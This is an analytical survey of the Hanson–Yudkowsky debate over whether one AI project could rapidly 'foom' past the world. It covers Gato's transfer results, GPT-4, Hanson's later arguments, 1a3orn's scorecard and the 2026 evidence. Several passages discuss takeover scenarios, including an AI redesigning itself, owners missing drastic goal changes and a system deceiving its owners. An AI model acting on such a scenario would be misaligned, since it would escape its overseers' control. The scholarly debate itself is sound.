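Most of Gato's training data came from other AI agents, which researchers had trained by trial and error for particular environments, and Gato learned to imitate them. Its design has few parts, but researchers first had to train many specialized agents. In this respect Gato looks more like Hanson's picture, in which broad ability depends on many pieces of earlier work.

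Reed and colleagues trained Gato on 604 tasks and scored it on a scale where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is the performance of the expert that supplied the data. It scored above 50 per cent on more than 450 tasks. The total overstates how varied the tasks were, because 254 of them came from DeepMind Lab, a single family of three-dimensional games. Gato averaged 91 per cent on those but only 31 per cent on a standard set of 51 Atari games.

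Training on many tasks also seems to have made Gato worse at Atari. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might close the gap, which is plausible because larger versions did perform better. But the comparison provides no evidence that learning hundreds of other tasks helped Gato play Atari.

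### A storage drive full of specialists

A machine-learning researcher on LessWrong asked whether Gato was any more general than a cloud storage drive that held all the specialist agents, with a short script to choose which one to run. The researcher agreed that Gato had distilled many agents into one network, which had learned to reproduce their behaviour. But a general agent should also show transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on another, and the researcher thought the paper's evidence on this was mostly or entirely negative.

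Reed and colleagues tested transfer by withholding four tasks from training. They then fine-tuned versions of a smaller Gato, with 364 million parameters, on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. One version had trained on everything else, one only on similar tasks, one only on images and text, and one had no prior training.

| New task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (simulated physics) | Training on everything worked best, then similar tasks; images and text alone gave no benefit |
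| Assembling an object (simulated robot arm) | Same order with a smaller gap; images and text alone made the results worse |
| Collecting apples in the right order (3D game) | Similar tasks were enough to approach the maximum score; images and text alone also helped |
| Boxing (Atari) | The version with no earlier training did best |

These results are mixed, and the researcher's summary is too harsh. The widest training gave the best results in the first two tasks, but similar tasks provided much of the benefit, and boxing is a clear failure.

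The results were less favorable to Gato in a further experiment on stacking blocks with a simulated robot arm. The version trained only on block stacking did best overall. A version trained only on simulated physics tasks also beat the full Gato, both before fine-tuning and after extensive fine-tuning. Reed and colleagues concluded that Gato might not be using what it had learned from text when it adapted to robot tasks.

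Gato's most striking success was learning to stack a blue block on a green one, when it had previously seen robots stack only red on blue. After 500 demonstrations, it succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts on a real robot arm, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch. Gato's earlier training therefore helped a great deal, but it included thousands of examples of the same arm stacking blocks, so the experiment cannot show whether training on Atari games or text contributed anything.

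Kokotajlo agreed that Gato was roughly what earlier progress should have led people to expect. He would have been surprised to see much transfer in such a small model trained on so few tasks, but he expected it in larger ones. He argued that once a network can handle new tasks with little or no extra training, it is better than a drive full of specialist programs. He also noted that people had produced some of the training data, such as the text, so there was no specialist program to store for that part.

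Gwern added that the expert might be a person, a search program too slow for normal use, or an agent that somebody had since deleted. It might also depend on information available only in a simulation, in which case it could not control a real robot. Gato's training on BabyAI, a set of games about following instructions, fits this argument well. The demonstrations came from a scripted program with access to extra information about the game. Gato learned to play without that information, scoring 93 per cent on average, so storing the original program would not have given the same result.

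The researcher replied that ordinary fine-tuning already provides transfer, and that the gains are largest between similar tasks. A developer with a fixed budget would probably do better to train on a moderately broad set of related tasks than on one task or every available task. This fits the stacking results, and neither Gwern nor Kokotajlo had evidence from Gato to refute it. Gwern showed that one network can be more useful than a collection of specialists, but a network can be useful without having a general capacity.

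In a LessWrong thread named after the Gato paper, *A Generalist Agent*, one commenter proposed testing Gato by asking it to stack objects and write a poem about them, which would combine two things it had practised separately. Another expected Gato to keep improving with more data but argued that most of the intelligence would be in the demonstrations. This applies Hanson's argument about content to Gato. A system that imitates people in every job might be able to do every job because it has seen demonstrations of each, rather than because it can work out new tasks.

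The same thread includes an estimate that Gato's final training run would cost about $49,000 at public cloud prices. This excludes the cost of training the specialists, but it suggests that many organisations with the data could have built a similar network. In *Gato's generalisation*, Oliver Sourbut took a deliberately sceptical position and denied that Gato was progress towards more capable general agents, although he expected such progress within the next two decades.

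### Transfer in later robots

*RoboCat* (2023), DeepMind's narrower next step, describes a single network that controls several kinds of robot arm, using an image of the finished job as its goal. Researchers fine-tune the network on a small set of human demonstrations of a new task, and it then practises by itself to collect more data. The paper calls this self-improvement, but it is not recursive self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, because the network does not redesign its own learning method. RoboCat relies on transfer between related tasks and bodies, which is where Gato's results were most encouraging.

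According to *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025), other researchers have begun to build agents on top of large models that already handle images and text. For example, RT-2's developers further trained such models on robot movements converted into tokens. This approach depends on knowledge from pictures and writing carrying over to physical control, a kind of transfer that did not appear in Gato's stacking tests.

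Differences between agents' bodies still cause difficulty. *Making Universal Policies Universal* uses one planner for several types of agent, but the planner has to produce different plans for them, because an agent that can only turn and move forward needs a different route from one that can step directly onto any neighbouring square. The paper still describes Gato as the agent trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks. By that account, three years after Gato nobody had trained a single agent on a wider mix, so nobody had directly tested the transfer that Kokotajlo expected from larger versions of it.

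## GPT-4, Hanson's continued doubts and attempts to score the debate

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and tested it on exams written for people. The same network scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, a passing score in every American state that uses the exam, and 5 out of 5 in biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which are taken by school pupils. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for either exam. But it scored only 2 out of 5 in Advanced Placement English literature, and ranked in the bottom 5 per cent on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

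OpenAI reported that GPT-4's exam results came mostly from its initial training on text, and that later training on human feedback made little difference. The company kept the network's size, design and training data secret, so outsiders could not properly apply the complexity test that came out of the AlphaGo Zero exchange.

### Why Hanson still doubted foom

Hanson had already granted in *Foom Update*, posted on 6 May 2022, that recent systems had fairly simple architectures and did impressively well on a wide range of tasks. He also thought that architecture substantially influenced their performance, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. He did not mention modules, but the post was a notable concession from someone who had expected a broad system to need thousands of good ones.

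Hanson thought foom was a separate matter. He said the systems of 2022 did "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and that their values were simple and separate from the rest of the system. People feared a different kind of system, one that would acquire unpredictable new values as it redesigned itself. The best systems were also not much better than the second and third best, which he counted as weak evidence against one system ever being vastly ahead.

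Hanson restated his position in early March 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people and less than two weeks before GPT-4 was released. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. He expected that sometime in the next few centuries it would go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it might double every few months. He thought AI was the most likely cause, but he still did not believe that one small venture would account for most of the growth.

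For that to happen, the venture would have to keep its rivals from using its key innovation the whole time. Its system would have to far outperform the others in most important areas, manage its own enormous internal coordination problems, and act as an agent with its own plans. For the outcome to be a catastrophe, the owners would also have to miss a drastic change in the system's goals when they tested it.

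Hanson granted that the rise of humans, of farming and of industry may each have followed from a single innovation. But he argued that these were the three biggest innovations in human history, and that each time large parts of the relevant world took off together. The first example is awkward for his argument, because he had said in 2008 that a species boundary kept chimpanzees from sharing whatever humans had stumbled on.

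Some people answered that a system trained only to predict the next token might match or beat humans, given enough data and hardware, and that action tokens would extend this to behaviour. On 7 March Hanson added a note that this would not be enough for a foom. He wrote that even to attempt one, the system would need to be very good at designing and testing new architectures, and he saw "no guarantee even with that". This is one of his more useful remarks because he names an ability that others can measure.

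In an essay later that year, Hanson put the probability of the foom scenario at much less than 1 per cent. He argued that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve a broad range of abilities and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. He therefore expected an innovation with all three properties to be rarer still.

One reader objected that the first two properties, lumpiness and breadth, go together. To use invented figures, if one innovation in ten has each property and the properties are independent, one in a thousand has all three. If half of the lumpy innovations are also broad, the share rises to one in 200 (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1). A method by which an AI could improve itself would probably be both lumpy and broad, so multiplying the rates as if they were independent makes a foom look less likely than it is.

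*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from March 2023, criticizes Hanson's use of historical trends. It argues that nobody would estimate the effect of a 100-megaton bomb on New York from the pace of past economic transitions, because they would start from what such a bomb does. It asks what rule determines when the trend is the better guide. Hanson answered in the comments that his critic had no other basis for estimating rates and was appealing only to uncertainty. He added that a system's superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth, since the system becomes superintelligent only after that growth.

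That second answer is sound but incomplete. Another commenter pointed out that owners could miss the growth even without a superintelligence deceiving them, because nobody had a good measure of dangerous abilities and no laboratory had a way to stop a training run when a model crossed some threshold. Hanson's confidence therefore depends on how well firms test their models, and in 2023 they were not testing them very well.

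### From modules to control

In 2014 Hanson's main reason for doubting a foom was that no small team could produce so many good modules. By 2023 he argued instead that large, broad, secret innovations are rare. The change began before GPT-3. *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists "How Lumpy AI Services?", from February 2019, among his main posts on the subject. The newer argument is more robust in one respect, because it could still be right even if a broadly capable system turns out to have a very simple design.

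Hanson also wrote more about control, comparing AI systems with large organisations, which are already "super-intelligences" beside any single person. Their leaders benefit themselves at the expense of owners and customers, but competition keeps these losses tolerable. Hanson thought people could live with losses two or four times as large from AI, as long as each venture remained a small part of the world. His argument assumes that no venture pulls far ahead, so anyone who doubts that will not find it reassuring.

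Hanson saw little point in working on the problem in advance. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that people would know more later and that resources spent early could have gone elsewhere. In 2023 he added that nobody in 1500 could have done much to prepare for controlling twentieth-century weapons or organisations.

By June 2022, Hanson felt that the discussion had left him behind, complaining in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (Hanson 2022) that it seemed years since the others had engaged with him. *robin hanson asks why not wait on ai risk* quotes his comparison of fear of AI to fear of admitting too many foreigners, or of giving the young too much freedom to question traditions. He has since said that the best single explanation of the disagreement is that some people "other" the AIs more, treating them as an alien group.

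Hanson returned to this in "Don't Other AIs" in September 2026. Of the twelve posts he published between 18 September and 26 October, it was the only one about AI, and ten of the others were about culture or morality. He may be right about why some people are afraid, but their motives have no bearing on whether one project could outpace the rest of the world.

### 1a3orn's scorecard

A few months after GPT-4 came out, 1a3orn searched the debate book for predictions that later events had tested. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives each point to the debater whose readers would have been less surprised by those events.

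| Prediction, with Yudkowsky in favour | Verdict | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyc is not a promising route to machine intelligence | Yudkowsky | Modern AI needs nothing from Cyc's database |
| AI will come before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI advanced while emulation stayed distant, but both men had been very unsure about timing |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Most developers now use one design, the transformer, and often reuse parts of trained networks |
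| One project's improvements will not help others much | Hanson | A better transformer would help with speech, images and text |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Progress since 2012 has depended on ever larger training runs |
| AI can skip most human content | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero learned without it, but GPT-4 relied on it |
| Simple architectures will generalise widely | Unclear | They do, but Yudkowsky did not plainly predict it |

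1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, and that the result could range from a draw to a clear win for Hanson depending on how the items were weighted. None of the seven items is foom itself, so someone could be wrong on most of them and still be right about the main question.

On human content, 1a3orn mentions two video games that are more like the real world than Go is, because players see only part of what is happening. DeepMind's StarCraft II program started from records of human play. 1a3orn says OpenAI's Dota 2 program did too, but it learned by playing against itself, with rewards that engineers designed to guide it. The language models are better evidence. Google's PaLM 2 paper credits 18 people for work on the data, more than it credits for work on the architecture.

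The last item depends on what the two men were disagreeing about. If it was how many insights AI requires, 1a3orn favours Hanson, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Yudkowsky comes out better if the dispute was about how simple the resulting system is. One commenter thought computing power accounted for most of the difference between the two models, and expected somebody to match GPT-4 within two or three years using very simple code and at most two new insights. The first system to reach a given level often contains many patches that later developers find they can remove, so progress can take many small steps, as Hanson expected, and still end in a simple design.

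### What the commenters disputed

Readers disagreed most about whether language models can share what they have learned. One thought it "approximately impossible" for two models to do this, and was surprised that 1a3orn had given Hanson the point. Developers can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their parameters, but only if the networks had the same starting point and shared the early part of their training. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop training from human feedback, also sided with Yudkowsky. He wrote that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and throw away a surprising amount.

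Others replied that there are easier ways to pass on knowledge. One is distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Hobbyists were already using GPT-4's answers this way to improve small models whose parameters anyone could download. Researchers had also connected an image network to a language model with a single linear mapping, leaving both networks unchanged.

This dispute is partly about what Yudkowsky meant by an AI's "source code". 1a3orn took it to mean the network's design, and published improvements to a design spread easily. A critic argued that the trained parameters are a better comparison, because they contain the model's actual ways of solving problems. An adjustment that improves one network's parameters is useless to another network. The critic is probably closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, but a rival does not need to copy a network's internal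 workings. Reading a paper, hiring one of the leader's employees or training on the leader's outputs may be enough to catch up.

On computing power, 1a3orn cited an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition 44-fold between 2012 and 2020. Over the same period, the computation used in a single large training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a combined improvement of at least 440,000-fold, and computing power accounts for about 70 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

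That share is uncertain because the 44-fold figure comes from one task. Another commenter cited estimates for computer vision in which the computation required fell by a factor of 1.3 to 10 each year, while the computation available grew about fourfold. Within that range, either trend could have contributed more.

One reader asked whether researchers in 2008 would have got further with a shipment of modern chips or with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and chose the paper. 1a3orn said that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, had combined known methods, and that the important step was running them on graphics chips. But 1a3orn admitted that the paper would probably have helped the researchers more.

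None of this supports Yudkowsky's rough estimate that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. Some language models run on laptops, but training them takes far larger machines, and 1a3orn found the small models much less capable.

The past importance of hardware is also only a limited guide to whether a foom could happen. New chips take time to build and install, whereas an AI that discovered a better algorithm could start using it at once, so several commenters thought algorithms had more potential for a sudden rise. One added that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which also need computing power. The foom question depends more on how much an AI could discover without more chips than on how much of the progress from 2012 to 2020 came from hardware or from algorithms.

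Christiano wanted to postpone judgement on most items, but he thought two were nearly settled, with Yudkowsky clearly ahead on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson clearly ahead on the importance of computing power, massive investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world. He would also have given Hanson the point on human content, because the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts.

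Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, had reached a similar view in 2022. He thought Hanson had been too favourable to Cyc and had overrated the need for many different modules. But he considered Hanson's general claim that computing power and content were central "closer to the mark" than Yudkowsky's view, and he found it hard to defend the idea of a small team taking over the world from a basement with mid-2000s computers.

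Another participant objected that Yudkowsky had persuaded a great many people since 2008. Garfinkel replied by imagining someone who, in 2020, gave a 50 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have led others to raise their estimates, but mostly to figures still much nearer zero, and that person could still have been overconfident. The reply is fair, but it shows only that winning converts is weak evidence of being right, not that Yudkowsky was wrong.

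### Breadth in late 2026

The systems of late 2026 are broad enough that the research group Epoch AI summarises each one with a single number. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by giving every model a capability, *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50 per cent. The index is useful for following progress, but it is poor evidence that the models have one general capacity, because the formula gives each model a single number whether or not its abilities share a common source. As with human test scores and *g*, many overlapping skills could produce a similar pattern. Models also improve on most benchmarks together because developers give them more data and computing power.

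The way developers now train these models gives Hanson some support, because he had expected them to rely on a market of suppliers. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. He argues that this will be pointless if models soon learn on the job by themselves. However, these companies supply training environments rather than modules, and a single network learns from all of them.

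Developers also rely less on imitation than they did in 2023. They give a model problems with checkable answers and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct ones. This produces long chains of reasoning, which let the model use more computation on each question. Tillman (2026) thinks these chains have probably sped up general progress. The method resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-play more than GPT-3's training on text. But the models are still trained first on an enormous amount of human text, so the method weakens Hanson's point about content without overturning it.

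Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks all these systems are the wrong place to look. His two 2025 posts, *Foom & Doom*, argue that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human brain uses and language models lack. People keep learning from experience for years, while a language model's parameters largely stay the same after training. Byrnes expects that once someone finds the core, a small team could go from an unimpressive program to superintelligence with little further research and modest computing power.

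If he is right, we can't learn much from the record of language models about whether a foom will happen. But his view is hard to test, because no success by a language model would count decisively against it. And the more language models can do, the less reason there is to think broad competence requires some missing core.

### Leads, AI research and jobs

Epoch AI's index can also show whether one developer has pulled ahead of the rest. Hanson thought none had by 2022. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, and a laboratory with a decisive secret might not release the model that used it. Laboratories might also stay level until an AI can improve its own design, which is when Yudkowsky's scenario begins.

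Hanson's March 2023 note made skill at designing and testing new architectures a condition of foom. That work is a large part of AI research, and a model can make its developers faster without doing it alone. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports a warning from the economist Anton Korinek, who leads research at Anthropic, that full automation of AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. That is much faster than Hanson's decade-long transition, but explosive growth would not have to be local.

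Hanson prefers to measure AI progress by how much work AI has taken over. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one speaker says Hanson likes to extrapolate the automated share of the economy. Because AI has automated so little of it, the trend suggests full automation will take centuries.

Recent labour studies do not show AI replacing workers on a large scale. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford did find that employment of young workers had weakened in the jobs most exposed to AI. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring.

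Employment figures may lag behind what the technology can do. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it with a staff of about thirty-five. He bases this estimate on his knowledge of the work, not on an experiment. He also treats whether AI should replace these people as a separate question from whether it could.

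The automated share of the economy is a good measure of how far AI has changed ordinary work, but it would give little warning of a foom. By definition, a foom would begin inside one project, and it could be well under way before it visibly affected employment.
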